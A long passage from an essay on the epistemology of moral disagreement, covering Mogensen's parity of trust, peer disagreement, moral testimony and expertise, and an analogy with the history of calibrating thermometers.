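Mogensen argues that she does not need it in either case. According to his principle of Parity of Trust, if Ann knows that Ben has a certain moral intuition, she has as strong an initial reason to accept what he intuits as she would if the intuition were hers, all else being equal. This leads to his Concessive Principle, according to which someone who believes a moral claim because she finds it intuitive has a defeater for her belief if she knows that another person believes the contrary because of a contrary intuition.

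Ann may keep her belief despite the defeater if she has another argument for it, or a reason to think Ben is more likely to be mistaken. In a brute conflict of intuition she has neither, so Mogensen thinks both should suspend judgement. This conclusion does not depend on the Equal Weight View. Two people with different intuitions do not have the same evidence, and they may not consider each other equally reliable, so they may not be peers on the usual definition. Mogensen thinks someone could agree with Kelly about peers and accept the Concessive Principle, or agree with Christensen and reject it.

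Mogensen gives two reasons why Ben's intuition may not count even when Ann already has evidence that he is reliable. First, if Ann thinks Ben is reliable because he usually agrees with her, then each disagreement gives her a reason to think him less reliable, as Enoch also argues. Second, Ben's good record on other questions may not carry over to the disputed one. In Mogensen's example, two people agree on every moral question except whether incest between consenting adults is wrong, so either could say that the other's record is no better than a coin toss at predicting a correct answer about incest.

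This second objection seems to apply equally to her own intuitions, because she and the other person have the same record on the other questions. If the other person's record is no evidence about who is right about incest, then neither is hers. She can avoid this conclusion only if her trust in her own intuitions never depended on a record, and then she needs to explain why her trust in other people's should depend on one.

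### An intuition that reverses within minutes

Mogensen's main argument for parity begins with a case in which one person's intuitions conflict at different times. In Judith Jarvis Thomson's Loop Case, a bystander can turn a trolley away from five people onto a side track, which loops back to the main track and leads to the five from the other side. If the bystander turns the trolley, it will hit a man on the side track, and only his body will stop it from reaching the five. Mogensen imagines considering this case carefully and finding it permissible to turn the trolley. He goes for a cigarette, forgets about trolleys, then comes back and rereads the case with equal care. This time, turning the trolley strikes him as wrong. He remembers his earlier intuition and has no reason to think either is more likely to be correct. It seems to him that he should suspend judgement.

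If only a person's present intuitions can guide his beliefs directly, then his earlier intuitions are merely facts about his past, just as another person's intuitions are merely facts about that person. When his intuition changes, he can side with the new one unless he has independent evidence that the old one was reliable. Mogensen considers this the wrong result and concludes that a person's past, present and future intuitions all provide equally strong initial reasons for belief.

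Wedgwood could respond that people usually have evidence that their recent intuitions were reliable. Mogensen answers that we can reach his verdict without adding any such evidence to the story. It is hard to be sure of this, because the person in the story reads the case carefully both times, and it is difficult not to assume that he was also sober and sensible before his cigarette.

One could also respond that the reversal shows a fault in his judgement, since at most one of the two intuitions can be correct. Mogensen replies that the same is true when his intuition conflicts with another person's. He adds that if the reversal showed a fault in how he judges trolley cases, he would have to doubt his verdict about the footbridge too. Yet it seems that he only has to doubt his verdict about the Loop Case.

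This reply is not entirely convincing. If a thermometer reads 68 degrees and then 72 a few minutes later, while the temperature stays the same, its owner learns that it is inconsistent. She would not learn this from a neighbour's thermometer that read 72. A thermometer can also be erratic at some temperatures and steady at others. Similarly, a person's judgement might be unstable about the Loop Case and sound about the footbridge. Someone whose intuition reverses may therefore have to suspend judgement because his intuition is unstable, not because his earlier intuition counts as much as his present one. If so, the example shows little about two people whose intuitions conflict but are stable.

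Wedgwood gives his own example in support of the opposite conclusion. Suppose he learns that he will one day find the police admirably tough-minded for torturing people they suspect of serious crimes. He thinks this information would by itself make it rational to expect his moral intuitions to get worse. He sees no reason why he must trust the future intuition as much as his present one.

Mogensen agrees that Wedgwood may dismiss the future intuition, but says that to do so Wedgwood need not assume his present view of torture is correct. One of the two intuitions must be badly mistaken, so something must have gone wrong at some point. Wedgwood knows enough about his present state of mind to rule out obvious sources of bias, but almost nothing about how he will come to approve of torture, so he can reasonably suspect his future self. The Loop Case has no such difference, because Mogensen knows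 what happened between his two intuitions, and none of it seems relevant.

This answer works only because Wedgwood knows so little about his future. Suppose he also learned that he would change his mind after years of careful thought, in good health and with no corrupting influences. He would no longer have an independent reason to suspect his future self, and Mogensen's view would apparently require him to stop believing now that such torture is wrong. Wedgwood could still regard the approval of torture as a sign that his moral sense had deteriorated. Many people will find this more reasonable, but Ferguson and Gustoff would each like to say the same about the other.

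### Parfit's divided person

If intuitions from different times count equally, Mogensen only needs to show that it does not matter whose they are. He uses an example from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A man's body is fatally injured, and surgeons transplant each half of his brain into a different body. Two people wake up, each with his character and apparent memories of his life. They can't both be him, since they are two people, and neither has a better claim to be him than the other. On one common view of identity, he would have survived if only one transplant had worked, but he ceases to exist because both did. Parfit found it hard to believe that a second success could be as bad as death, and concluded that identity is not what matters in survival.

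In Mogensen's version, the injured man knows that surgeons will transplant at least one half of his brain, and that the recipient will think it permissible to turn the trolley in the Loop Case. He does not know whether there will be a second transplant. Suppose future intuitions count only when they are one's own. Then, if there is no second transplant, he has a reason to think that turning the trolley is permissible. If there is one, the intuition will belong to somebody else and he has no such reason, even if both of the resulting people will find turning the trolley permissible. Mogensen calls this bizarre, which seems right, since a second operation has no bearing on whether someone may turn a trolley.

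One could reply that what matters is psychological continuity, the chains of memory and other mental links that connect a person with his earlier self. Parfit thought this continuity, not identity, gave people a special reason to care about their own future. Mogensen objects that such links also exist, to a slight degree, between different people. When a listener believes a speaker, her belief has caused his, somewhat as an experience causes a later memory. Suppose he has no good reason to believe her but accepts claim after claim anyway. Each claim he accepts links him more closely to her, so if continuity is a reason for trust, he gradually gains a reason to trust her intuitions. Mogensen denies that an irrational way of forming beliefs could become rational through repetition.

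This argument is less persuasive than the one about the transplants, because believing what someone says seems very different from remembering one's own past. A defender of continuity could count only links that arise in the normal way, as memories do. Mogensen doubts that anyone could define the normal way for every possible kind of mind, but a definition for human beings might be enough.

### Which premise to reject

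Mogensen's conclusion follows from two premises. The first is that a person's past, present and future intuitions count equally, and the second is that it makes no difference whose intuitions they are. Wedgwood has to reject the first but not the second, because if Ann could somehow base her beliefs directly on Ben's intuitions, his view would give her no reason not to. But he has to accept that people whose intuition has just reversed may follow the new one, unless they have independent evidence that the earlier one was reliable. Anyone who finds this unacceptable but still wants to favour their own intuitions over other people's has to say that identity or something similar matters, and then explain why a second transplant would make a difference.

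Mogensen has to deny that having an intuition gives someone a stronger reason for belief than knowing that another person has it. This is awkward for intuitionists who think an intuition justifies a belief simply because of what it is like to have it. It is easier to accept for those who think people are entitled to assume their intuitions are reliable until they learn otherwise, since it would be odd if this entitlement covered only one's own intuitions. Mogensen must also give everybody the same initial trust, including Gustoff. He admits that most people don't do this, and quotes Michael Huemer's remark that very few people trust another person's intuitions as much as their own.

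The two views will often give similar advice. Wedgwood can allow Ben's intuition to count heavily against Ann's if she knows he is careful and fair-minded, and Mogensen can allow her to discount it if she knows he is prejudiced. The views differ most over strangers about whom Ann knows nothing but their verdict.

### Moral verdicts without reasons

Mogensen and Wedgwood disagree about how much other people's moral verdicts count, but some philosophers think that special rules apply to using such verdicts at all. A person can decide whether to wear a coat by reading a thermometer, without knowing why it is cold. But suppose a reliable friend tells Nadia that eating meat is wrong, and Nadia believes it without finding out why. Even if the belief is true, she cannot explain what is wrong with eating meat, or work out whether eating eggs is wrong too. Alison Hills holds that a moral verdict without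 its reasons gives no moral understanding. Sarah McGrath likewise thinks that a person who defers to a moral expert falls short of the ideal of "doing the right thing for the reasons that make it right".

According to Mogensen, Hills argues that other people's word generally counts for less on moral questions, so people need not suspend judgement over some moral disagreements even though they would have to if the subject were not moral. The importance of understanding does not seem to support this. Nobody can understand why pushing the man is wrong unless it is wrong, so if Ben's verdict makes it less likely to be wrong, it also makes it less likely that Ann understands the case. Her desire to understand gives her a good reason to think about the case herself and to ask Ben for his reasons, but no reason to think he is mistaken. And if she suspends judgement, she is not taking his word for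 anything.

Paulina Sliwa goes further in *In Defense of Moral Testimony* (2012). She argues that deferring to someone about morality is legitimate because it is not a special case. Deferring does seem sensible in some cases. Wedgwood describes a friend who agrees with you about almost all moral questions of a certain kind, and who has always persuaded you in the end when you disagreed. He thinks it would be rational to consider her intuitions more reliable than your own. If she disagreed with you again, it would be strange to ignore her until she had explained herself, when her explanations have always convinced you before. Accepting her verdict also wouldn't prevent you from understanding it later.

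### Checking one's answers without copying

In *Autonomy, Understanding, and Moral Disagreement* (2010), Nguyen argues against "moral self-sufficiency", the view that a person's own reasoning should entirely determine her moral beliefs and her confidence in them. *An Ethics of Uncertainty* (Nguyen 2011) distinguishes two forms of this view. Under the stricter form, people should not use others' moral opinions at all. Under the more moderate form, they may learn arguments from others and think again when someone disagrees, but may then ignore the fact that the other person still disagrees. Nguyen thinks both are wrong, because even a person who checks her reasoning twice may make the same mistake both times.

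Robert Paul Wolff holds an especially strict form of the opposing view in *In Defense of Anarchism* (1970). He thinks autonomous people may learn about their obligations from others only as mathematicians learn from one another, by hearing arguments that they can see are valid. Nguyen grants this for the sake of argument, but distinguishes two ways to use someone's moral opinion. Ann could adopt Ben's opinion because he holds it, which Nguyen counts as a form of obedience. Or she could treat their disagreement as evidence about how well each of them is judging. Similarly, a student who has to do her own homework may not copy her partner's answers, but she may compare them with hers and doubt both when they differ.

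Nguyen argues that evidence of this second kind is not moral evidence. Ann would have reason to doubt a moral verdict she reached while on drugs, just as Carmen has reason to doubt her logic, and no sensible theory of autonomy could forbid Ann to take the drugs into account. Nguyen thinks disagreement can give her the same sort of reason for doubt. She has done all the moral reasoning herself and then checked it, so in his view she is more autonomous than if she had ignored Ben.

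This is a good answer to Wolff if Ben is the only person who disagrees with Ann, because she then has to do no more than suspend judgement. Checking is harder to separate from copying when several people disagree with her. Suppose that Ann and three others are each right 80 per cent of the time, with independent errors, and that pushing was beforehand as likely to be permissible as not. If all three contradict her, the probability that she is right falls to about 6 per cent. She should then be fairly sure that pushing is permissible, although she has grasped no reason for thinking so. She has only used their verdicts to check her own, yet she ends up with the opinion she would have formed by copying theirs. So if something is wrong with moral deference, the problem is probably not how confident other people's verdicts make her.

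### The value of trusting oneself

Pasnau (2014), in *Disagreement and the value of self-trust*, suggests a different reason for keeping one's beliefs despite disagreement. He accepts that in many disagreements the evidence requires people to suspend judgement. In *Veiled Disagreement* (2014), he even argues that a rational person would consider all the details of a dispute as if she did not know which side she was on. But he thinks that trusting oneself is good in itself, and that this can make it permissible to believe more than the evidence supports.

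Pasnau's main example is a political dispute. Mike thinks it is wrong for a government to tax the wealthy to help the poor, and Elinor thinks this is one of the most important things a government does. They consider each other equally intelligent and well informed, and have discussed the matter at length. Elinor does not find Mike's arguments at all persuasive. To suspend judgement, she would have to take seriously a view she sees no merit in, merely because Mike holds it. He thinks this would alienate her from how things seem to her, and that nobody should blame her for refusing. He would not blame her for suspending judgement either.

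Pasnau does not think that self-trust is always admirable. In another example, David and Kathrin are skiing in avalanche country and dig a trench to test the snow, where they find hard layers between soft ones. David remembers from their safety class that this is a sign of danger, but Kathrin remembers that it means the snow is stable. Pasnau thinks it would be wrong for Kathrin to insist on her own memory. It would be just as silly to insist on one's own memory of a cupcake recipe, so the danger is not the whole explanation. He thinks the difference is that Elinor has thought about politics for a long time and her views are part of who she is, which isn't true of Kathrin's memory about snow.

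Elinor seems to face a contradiction if she accepts all this. She believes that the tax is just, but she also accepts that the evidence gives her view only a 50 per cent chance of being true. Pasnau's solution is that she should believe her view is very likely true, while recognising that if she cared only about truth, she would put the chance at 50 per cent. He compares her to people who believe something without any doubt when their evidence makes it 99 per cent likely. But treating 99 per cent as certainty departs much less from the evidence than treating 50 per cent as a high probability.

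Even if Pasnau is right that Elinor may keep her belief, he has not given her a reason to think it is true, nor does he claim to. His view is also difficult to apply to moral questions, because Elinor benefits from trusting herself but other people may suffer if she is mistaken. A slaveholder might have found it deeply alienating to doubt that slavery was permissible, but this hardly seems a good reason for him to have remained confident. Pasnau can reply that other values may outweigh the value of self-trust, but he admits he cannot say how to weigh them.

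Barker (2020), in *Principles of Disagreement, the Practical Case for Epistemic Self-Trust*, sees a conflict between self-trust, meaning optimism about the reliability of one's own ways of forming beliefs, and rules that require people to revise their beliefs when others disagree. People may find it hard to stay optimistic while following such rules, and they may need some optimism to think about anything. That would be a practical reason not to follow the rules too strictly, but it would not make either side of a disagreement more likely to be right.

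### Keeping one's confidence and refusing to defer

The value of understanding seems more relevant to what people should do than to how confident they should be. Suppose the three people who contradict Ann tell her she ought to push the man, and she comes to think they are probably right, although she still can't see why. She might reasonably refuse to kill him until she can see a reason herself. If she pushed him, she would be responsible for his death, and her only justification would be that other people approved. Nguyen makes a similar criticism of a soldier who carries out orders without asking whether they are permissible. But Ann can refuse for this reason without being confident that pushing is wrong.

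Nguyen thinks that disagreement should lead us to doubt ourselves, and that this doubt should lead us to act with restraint. This is sensible advice for someone who is about to punish or condemn another person because of a disputed intuition. It is less helpful in the footbridge case, where people disagree about whether to hold back. If the people who disagree with Ann are right, she would wrongly let five people die by doing nothing.

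## Telling who is reliable about morality

How far Ann should trust Ben's moral opinions depends on how reliable he is, and most of the examples so far have assumed a figure for this. The owner of a thermometer can start to measure its reliability by putting it in melting ice. It is much harder to see how anyone could find out whether Ben is a good judge of right and wrong, or whether Ann is. Comparing them may be easier than measuring the reliability of either, and might be enough to decide which of them should defer to the other.

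### What makes someone a peer

Killoren distinguishes three definitions of a peer. The first is the familiar one, based on expected accuracy. In Elga's slightly more exact wording, Ben is Ann's peer if she thinks that, should they disagree, each is equally likely to be the one who is mistaken. The second is Kelly's, based on intellectual virtues. Ann and Ben are peers if they are equally intelligent, thoughtful and free from bias, and equally familiar with the evidence and arguments. The third is based on actual reliability. They are peers if their ways of forming beliefs about the kind of question at issue produce true beliefs equally often, whether or not anybody knows this.

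These definitions can give different results. Ann may think a friend is clever, honest and well informed, but still expect the friend to be wrong if they disagree about politics. Elga thinks it would be odd to call that friend her peer on political questions.

The relevant virtues also vary with the subject. In Killoren's example, good eyesight matters more than intelligence for deciding whether a passer-by was Tom Cruise, but intelligence matters more in mathematics. He suggests that a person needs enough intelligence to understand a moral case, but it is hard to say what else makes someone's moral intuitions good. Some people might think compassion makes a person a better judge of the footbridge case, while others might think it makes her a worse one because she pictures the man on the bridge more vividly than the five on the track. They would have to settle part of their moral disagreement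 before they could agree on who has the relevant virtues.

Ann would most like to know about actual reliability, but she can only act on her estimate. Killoren notes that if her estimate were all that mattered, she would have to give Ben's view equal weight even if she thought well of him for very bad reasons. So she needs good reasons for her estimate, and if the independence requirement is correct, she cannot get them from the question in dispute.

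### Ann and Beth on abortion

Elga worried that the Equal Weight View might force people to suspend judgement on almost everything controversial, since most of us have intelligent friends on both sides. He answers that people rarely count those friends as peers. In his example, a different Ann and her friend Beth are at opposite ends of the political spectrum and disagree about whether abortion is permissible. They have also discussed whether human beings have souls, whether doctors may withhold treatment from certain terminally ill infants, and whether rights are an important part of ethics, and Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of these questions. So even when Ann sets aside her reasoning about abortion, she expects Beth to be wrong about it.

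Elga contrasts this with a disagreement about the product of 5,243,324 and 922. Ann can judge a friend's arithmetic by the friend's training and past results, without relying on any view about this product.

One could object that Ann has no right to rely on her views about souls and rights, because Beth disputes those too, and that perhaps she should set aside the whole cluster of questions as one large disagreement. Elga replies that there would then be no fact about how reliable Ann thinks Beth is. He compares her to someone who has met the singer Jennifer Lopez and also read about her in the tabloids. That person can say what she thinks of Lopez apart from what she has read in them, but not what she would think of Lopez apart from her belief that the Earth exists. Ann may still consider Beth good at mathematics and film criticism, but she relies partly on her own ethical views to judge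 whether those talents make people good at ethics. Once they set aside the whole cluster, neither woman has grounds to count the other as a peer, so the Equal Weight View does not require either to give way.

Elga admits that if Ann and Beth shared most of their political outlook and differed only on abortion and a few related matters, Ann might well have to give Beth's opinion significant weight. He thinks few heated disputes are like this.

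McGrath took the opposite view in *Moral Disagreement and Moral Expertise* (2008). In a passage that Killoren quotes, she says she would expect Ann and Beth to agree that slavery is abhorrent, that it is wrong to hurt people for one's own amusement, that an act's being a lie at least counts against it, "and about countless other issues". She thinks this agreement gives Ann a reason to consider Beth about as likely as herself to get the hard questions right.

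McGrath is right that Ann would still have plenty of evidence about Beth's reliability. If Ann sets aside abortion, souls and the treatment of dying infants, most of everyday morality remains, and Beth does well on it by Ann's standards, but so does nearly everyone. Two people who both condemn slavery may differ greatly in how well they judge abortion, just as two pupils who can both add single digits may differ greatly at long division. The views they share give Ann a good reason to take Beth seriously, but are weaker evidence that the two are equally reliable on the questions they disagree about.

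Killoren adds that even if Ann and Beth are equals, Ann need not end up undecided. If nine other peers agree with Ann, Beth is outnumbered ten to one.

### Disagreement about almost everything

Vavova (2014), in *Moral Disagreement and Moral Skepticism*, generalizes Elga's point by arguing that the deeper a disagreement goes, the less undisputed ground there is for judging how reliable either party is. Her first example is a leak in her office ceiling, which she blames on ice. Suppose someone disagrees, and all she knows about him is that he is human. He may come from Wisconsin and know more about ice than she does, or he may be a Californian who has never seen snow. She cannot tell whether he is her peer, so she does not know how much weight to give his opinion.

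In deep moral disagreements, people can lack the information they need to tell who is reliable. Vavova imagines disagreeing about abortion with three people. One shares all her other moral views, another is at the opposite end of the political spectrum, and the third, Clarisse, is a homicidal sociopath who disagrees with her on every moral question. The first person's disagreement should trouble her most, because their agreement on all other moral questions is independent evidence that the first person is a good judge. She has no such evidence about Clarisse's judgment.

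Nathan King argues that if someone cannot say whether she is better placed than the person who disagrees with her, this undermines her belief to some extent, even if she has no evidence that the other person is a peer. Sidgwick's principle is similarly strict. Vavova thinks people have to revise a belief only when they have good independent reason to consider the other person at least as reliable as themselves. To show that the stricter rule demands too much, she imagines Zelda, who disagrees with her about everything, including whether snow is white. With every belief in dispute, she would have no independent reason to trust herself, so the stricter rule would require her to give up nearly all her beliefs. Vavova concludes that this rule leads to a general scepticism that has little to do with disagreement.

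This argument is reasonable, but it oddly implies that near-total disagreement may unsettle people less than partial disagreement. Two people who disagree on every yes-or-no question can be equally reliable only if each is right half the time, whereas two who disagree on 10 questions in 100 could both be right 95 per cent of the time. Someone who assumes that her moral judgement is better than chance can therefore accept her like-minded friend, but not Clarisse, as an equal.

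But the arithmetic does not show which of them is the good judge, and Clarisse could reason in the same way. If a neighbour's thermometer differed from one's own by 20 degrees every day, it would be strange to find such a large gap reassuring. Vavova does not claim that people may feel reassured. She thinks the conciliatory view does not tell them whether to keep their confidence in such cases, and that the answer must come from a wider theory of rationality, which philosophers are still working on.

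It seems acceptable to discount one Clarisse, because a single such person tells us little about how often human moral judgement goes wrong. It is less acceptable when the disagreement is between communities. Suppose Ann learns Beth's moral views one at a time. Their disagreement over abortion shakes Ann's confidence, but as she discovers more disagreements, she stops regarding Beth as a peer and her confidence returns. Yet on each of those questions, at least one of them is mistaken. Ann may no longer have grounds to think Beth is as reliable as she is, but she has also learned of many more errors that might be her own.

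Elga considers the complaint that, under his view, people should listen only to those who already agree with them. He replies that they should still hear opposing arguments with an open mind, and that most people differ only a little from their friends on related issues, so they should often defer more than they do. This does not fully answer the complaint, because someone who hears opposing arguments with an open mind may still find them unconvincing, in which case they will have almost no effect on her.

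### Judging people by their moral views

Kieran Setiya, in *Knowing Right from Wrong* (2012), thinks people can judge others more directly. He imagines meeting a stranger who agrees with him about everything outside ethics, but believes that we should be utterly selfish, or that we should maximise total happiness no matter who is harmed. If the stranger counts as a peer, the conciliatory view implies that Setiya should stop believing that the stranger is wrong. He finds this absurd. "We should not defer to moral monsters but condemn them", he writes, in a passage that Vavova quotes.

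He is not satisfied with Elga's answer that there may be no fact about how reliable the stranger seems once so much is in dispute. He argues that if this is indeterminate, then how confident one should be about the disputed moral questions should also be indeterminate, which is hardly better than having to suspend judgement. Vavova replies that the conciliatory view only covers how to respond to one kind of evidence. She compares it to David Lewis's Principal Principle, on which a person who knows the objective chance of an event should roughly match her credence to it. When she doesn't know the chance, the principle does not apply, but she may still have other good reasons to expect the event.

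Setiya instead lets the moral evidence itself count in deciding who is reliable. If an act would cause pointless suffering, that is evidence that the act is wrong, and so also evidence that anyone who approves of it is a bad judge. On this view, the stranger's many mistakes count heavily against him, and the lack of a neutral way to assess his reliability is not by itself a reason to dismiss his disagreement.

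This makes better sense of how people respond to cruelty. But it gives up the independence requirement, at least in ethics, so it is hard to see what would stop Ann from dismissing a like-minded friend in the same way. Setiya could answer that the friend's good judgement on other questions counts in her favour. Gustoff is a harder problem, because he too will appeal to what he regards as moral evidence. Setiya can say that Gustoff has misjudged the evidence, as Kelly can say of the mathematician's colleagues, but this does not give them a test both would accept.

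Vavova thinks the most troubling disagreements are between friends who share a moral outlook but differ on, say, euthanasia, and perhaps between moral philosophers who differ on basic principles. She accepts that people should often be agnostic in these cases, but says they already had reason to be cautious because the evidence is poor and bias is common. She adds that philosophers who disagree about principles can disagree less about what to do. Kant and John Stuart Mill both give us reason not to kick puppies, Mill because it hurts the puppies and Kant because it corrupts the kicker. It is unclear how many disputes between peers remain. According to *Moral Peer Disagreement and the Limits of Higher-Order Evidence*, researchers have studied moral disagreement in general but apparently not disagreement among moral peers.

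### McGrath on moral expertise

Even if Ann and Beth are equally reliable, both may be bad judges, and comparing them with each other can't rule this out.

McGrath compares controversial moral judgements, such as those about abortion and capital punishment, to judgements about "unique green", the shade that is neither bluish nor yellowish. As Fakhri (2021) explains in *How to Stand Your Ground in the Face of Moral Disagreement*, people with normal colour vision pick different shades. Some of them may be detecting unique green reliably, but none of them can know that they are, because there is no other way to find out which shade it is. We can tell whether a car mechanic is reliable, because anyone can see whether the car works afterwards. McGrath thinks we have no such check on controversial moral judgements, so she denies that they amount to knowledge. She does not extend this to moral beliefs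 that nearly everyone shares.

Fakhri objects that McGrath's argument would also undermine some of those shared beliefs. He imagines that everyone who has ever lived comes back to life with the beliefs they died with. We could settle many scientific disputes with them by showing them the evidence gathered since they died. But many of them would think slavery permissible, and we would have no independent check that we are the better judges. Her argument would then imply that we do not know that slavery is wrong. Fakhri sees no reason to discount the opinions of the dead, since a friend's disagreement still counts after he dies. He concludes that we should reject the demand for an independent check, because it is far more obvious that slavery is wrong than that we need such a check.

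It is more obvious to us, but a confident defender of slavery in 1750 could have used the same argument for the opposite conclusion. Fakhri believes there has been moral progress but admits he does not know how we recognise it. At best, he has shown that we can know some moral truths without an independent check, not that we have found one.

Other critics argue that some people can show they are better placed than their opponents. King (2011), in *McGrath on Moral Knowledge*, argues that McGrath's key premise is inadequately supported and probably false. McGrath conceded to King that people on one side of a moral controversy may once have had reason to think themselves less likely to be mistaken, but denied that this is true of present controversies. Sherman (2014), in *Moral Disagreement and Epistemic Advantages*, replies that supporters of marriage equality and gender equality are in that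 position now. If one side of such a dispute relies on a factual mistake or an obvious prejudice, the other side can point this out. This helps show who is more reliable, but not in a brute conflict of intuition, where neither side has made such a mistake.

### Whether training makes philosophers reliable

Some philosophers think that studying moral philosophy makes people better judges of moral cases, much as medical training makes doctors better at diagnosis. They use this "expertise defence" against experiments in which irrelevant factors distort ordinary people's intuitions. Jesper Ryberg argues that philosophers lack the feedback that expertise requires. A chess player who makes a bad move often loses the game, but a philosopher who rejects a theory because it has a counterintuitive implication does not later find out whether she was right.

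Rini, in *Analogies, moral intuitions, and the expertise defence*, replies that philosophers check each intuition against other intuitions and against general principles, and revise whichever fit badly. Ryberg could object that these checks also rely on intuition. But Rini thinks perception has the same limitation, since we can assess what we see only by comparing it with other things we perceive. She argues that physicists and doctors also test their observations and principles against one another, and that judges test decisions against legal principles and precedents. If the lack of an outside check ruled out moral expertise, it would also rule out expertise in physics, medicine and law.

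Ryberg also points out that chess beginners have few opinions about a difficult position, whereas people without philosophical training readily give opinions about difficult moral cases. He takes this to show that philosophers' intuitions do not come from their special experience. Rini answers that laypeople also have confident opinions about how objects move, what illness they have and whether a defendant is guilty. This reply is convincing, because people can have strong opinions about a subject before training improves those opinions.

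Rini's reply about feedback is less convincing. She suggests that the checks on doctors' judgments may not be fully independent, since what people observe can depend on the theories they hold. But a patient may die even though every theory the doctor accepts predicted recovery, and the doctor does not need the disputed theory to see that the patient has died. Law is more like ethics, since a judge who gets a case wrong may learn of it only when a higher court overturns the decision. However, what courts accept helps to make a decision legally correct, while moral realists deny that philosophers' agreement could make an act right.

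Rini wants to show only that this kind of objection fails, not that training in philosophy works. She notes that experiments so far cast doubt on whether philosophers are less prone to bias. Training may well make them quicker to see that two of their judgements conflict, but it does not show them which one to give up.

### Cummins on calibrating intuitions

Cummins (1998), in *Reflections on reflective equilibrium*, raises a similar problem for philosophical intuitions in general. When Galileo reported mountains on the Moon, his critics could ask whether the telescope had produced them. Cummins says the proper response was to point it at things whose size, shape and colour people already knew. Irikefe, in *The Calibration Challenge to Philosophical Intuitions*, sets out what a similar test of intuitions would need. The correct answers to the test would have to come from something other than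 intuition. Experts' intuitions would not do, because nobody has checked those either. Answers that everyone already accepts would not do, because testing people is pointless if we know beforehand that they will all pass.

Cummins thinks that a complete theory of the subject could supply the answers needed to calibrate intuitions about it. But people with such a theory could use it to answer all their questions, so he concludes that people can calibrate their intuitions only when they no longer need them.

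This overlooks that we can know some of the answers independently without knowing all of them. Melting ice lets us check a thermometer at only one temperature, but a thermometer that passes is more trustworthy at others too. Similarly, Irikefe quotes Edouard Machery's observation that people tested Galileo's telescope on towers and other objects on Earth, not on the features of the Moon it was supposed to reveal, and that opponents such as Martin Horky exploited this gap. Their point was fair, but the tests still gave some reason to trust the telescope.

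Irikefe's main objection is that Cummins's standard would rule out eyesight. An eye specialist who tests a patient with a letter chart relies on her own eyes to read it. Anyone who tested her eyes relied on their own, so at some point we have to trust somebody's sight without a prior check. Brian Weatherson suggests that the senses differ from intuition because they can check one another, as when someone touches a stick that looks bent in water. Irikefe replies that nobody has calibrated the other senses either, so by Cummins's standard, checking sight against them would be like using an uncalibrated mercury thermometer to calibrate a platinum one. Thermometer makers once faced much the same difficulty.

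### How people learned to check thermometers

The first makers of thermometers had no accurate thermometer to compare theirs with. They could not simply check their thermometers against melting ice, because finding out that ice always melts at the same temperature seems to require a thermometer. The philosopher and historian Hasok Chang describes how they solved this problem in *Inventing Temperature* (2004).

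Investigators started from the sense of touch, which is good enough to show that liquid in a narrow glass tube rises as it gets warmer. Such a tube without numbers, called a thermoscope, can show whether one thing is hotter than another. Investigators used thermoscopes to look for fixed points, events that always happen at the same temperature. Early proposals included body heat, the melting of butter and the air in deep cellars. Even the boiling of water was less steady than people had hoped. One eighteenth-century thermometer marks 204 degrees Fahrenheit for water starting to boil and 212 for water boiling vigorously. In 1777 a committee of the Royal Society recommended using the steam above the water, whose temperature was steadier.

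Once people had learned to trust the instruments, they could use them to correct the sense of touch. Lukewarm water feels cold to a hand that has been in hot water and warm to a hand that has been in cold water, but the thermoscope shows the same level either way. Chang emphasises that people can use an imperfect standard to build a better one.

If a maker marks thermometers 0 where water freezes and 100 where it boils, and divides the space between into equal steps, thermometers containing different liquids will agree at those two points but disagree between them. When one with mercury reads 50, one with alcohol reads about 44 and one with water about 26. To find out which liquid expands evenly as the temperature rises, it seems we would already have to know the temperature, just as Cummins thinks we would already have to know the answers to test our intuitions.

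In the 1840s the French physicist Victor Regnault found a way to test thermometers without knowing the true temperature. He reasoned that if a type of thermometer is accurate, all thermometers of that type must agree with one another. Mercury thermometers failed this test because those made from different kinds of glass agreed at 0 and 100 degrees but differed by several degrees at high temperatures. Air thermometers agreed closely even when he filled them with air of different densities. This gave him a good reason to prefer air thermometers, though it did not prove them right, since they might all have shared an error.

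### Fixed points and consistency in ethics

The obvious candidates for fixed points in ethics are judgements that nearly everyone accepts, such as that it is wrong to torture children for fun. Cummins is right that a test is pointless if we know beforehand that everyone will pass, but a few people may fail this one. Gustoff, who thinks we should treat the weak with contempt, would probably do badly, and this would be a reason to doubt his judgement on less familiar questions.

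People can recognise melting ice without knowing its temperature, and then use thermoscopes to check whether that temperature is always the same. But they often have little reason to treat a moral judgement as a fixed point besides its wide acceptance. In a society that took slavery for granted, its permissibility might have looked like a fixed point. Investigators sometimes chose bad fixed points for temperature too, but they could discover this by comparing them with steadier ones. A critic of slavery would have had to appeal to other moral judgements, and slaveholders could have replied that slavery was an exception.

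Even good fixed points would not solve the problem of the alcohol thermometer. Two thermometers can agree at both ends of the scale and differ in the middle, and two people can likewise agree about torture and about helping a drowning child but disagree about abortion. So the moral background that Ann and Beth share does not establish that they are equally reliable on hard questions.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes coherence as a test of moral beliefs. It differs from Regnault's test because people trying to make their moral views coherent may reject an intuition that does not fit, while Regnault could not make mercury thermometers pass by ignoring the readings that disagreed. People can therefore reach coherence even if many of their original intuitions were wrong. Ferguson and Gustoff might both end up with coherent views and still disagree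 about how to treat the poor.

A closer parallel is to test whether moral judgements stay the same under irrelevant changes. Regnault tested thermometers by varying the glass and the density of the air inside, which made no difference to the temperature he was measuring, and checking whether the readings changed. We can similarly change the order of moral cases, their wording, or the time of day, and see whether people give the same verdicts. If someone's verdict on the Loop Case changes after a cigarette, we can tell that her judgement of that case is unsteady without knowing whether it is permissible to turn the trolley. Her judgement that it is wrong to torture children will probably not change. We can therefore sort moral judgements into more and less trustworthy ones without the independent answers that Cummins and McGrath find missing. However, this test can't detect errors that people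 make consistently, such as many slaveholders' belief that slavery was permissible.

Thermometers eventually had to pass more demanding tests. Physicists used temperature in laws about gases, engines and the melting of metals, and a badly wrong scale would have made those laws fail in ways that anyone could see. Moral views also have visible effects, since a society that accepts cruelty will contain more suffering. But to count that suffering as evidence against the society's moral views, we have to judge that suffering is bad and that nothing justifies it in this case. Most people would accept the first judgement, but defenders of a cruel practice usually dispute the second.

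## How far moral intuitions differ between and within communities

To test how consistent moral intuitions are, we need to know how often people contradict one another and themselves about moral questions. Psychologists and anthropologists have gathered plenty of evidence on both, but little of it measures intuitions directly. Surveys usually record verdicts, which may go against a person's own intuitions, as many act utilitarians' verdicts about the surgeon probably do. Anthropologists often record social norms, the rules that a community teaches or enforces, which some members may privately reject.

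### Early evidence of deep differences

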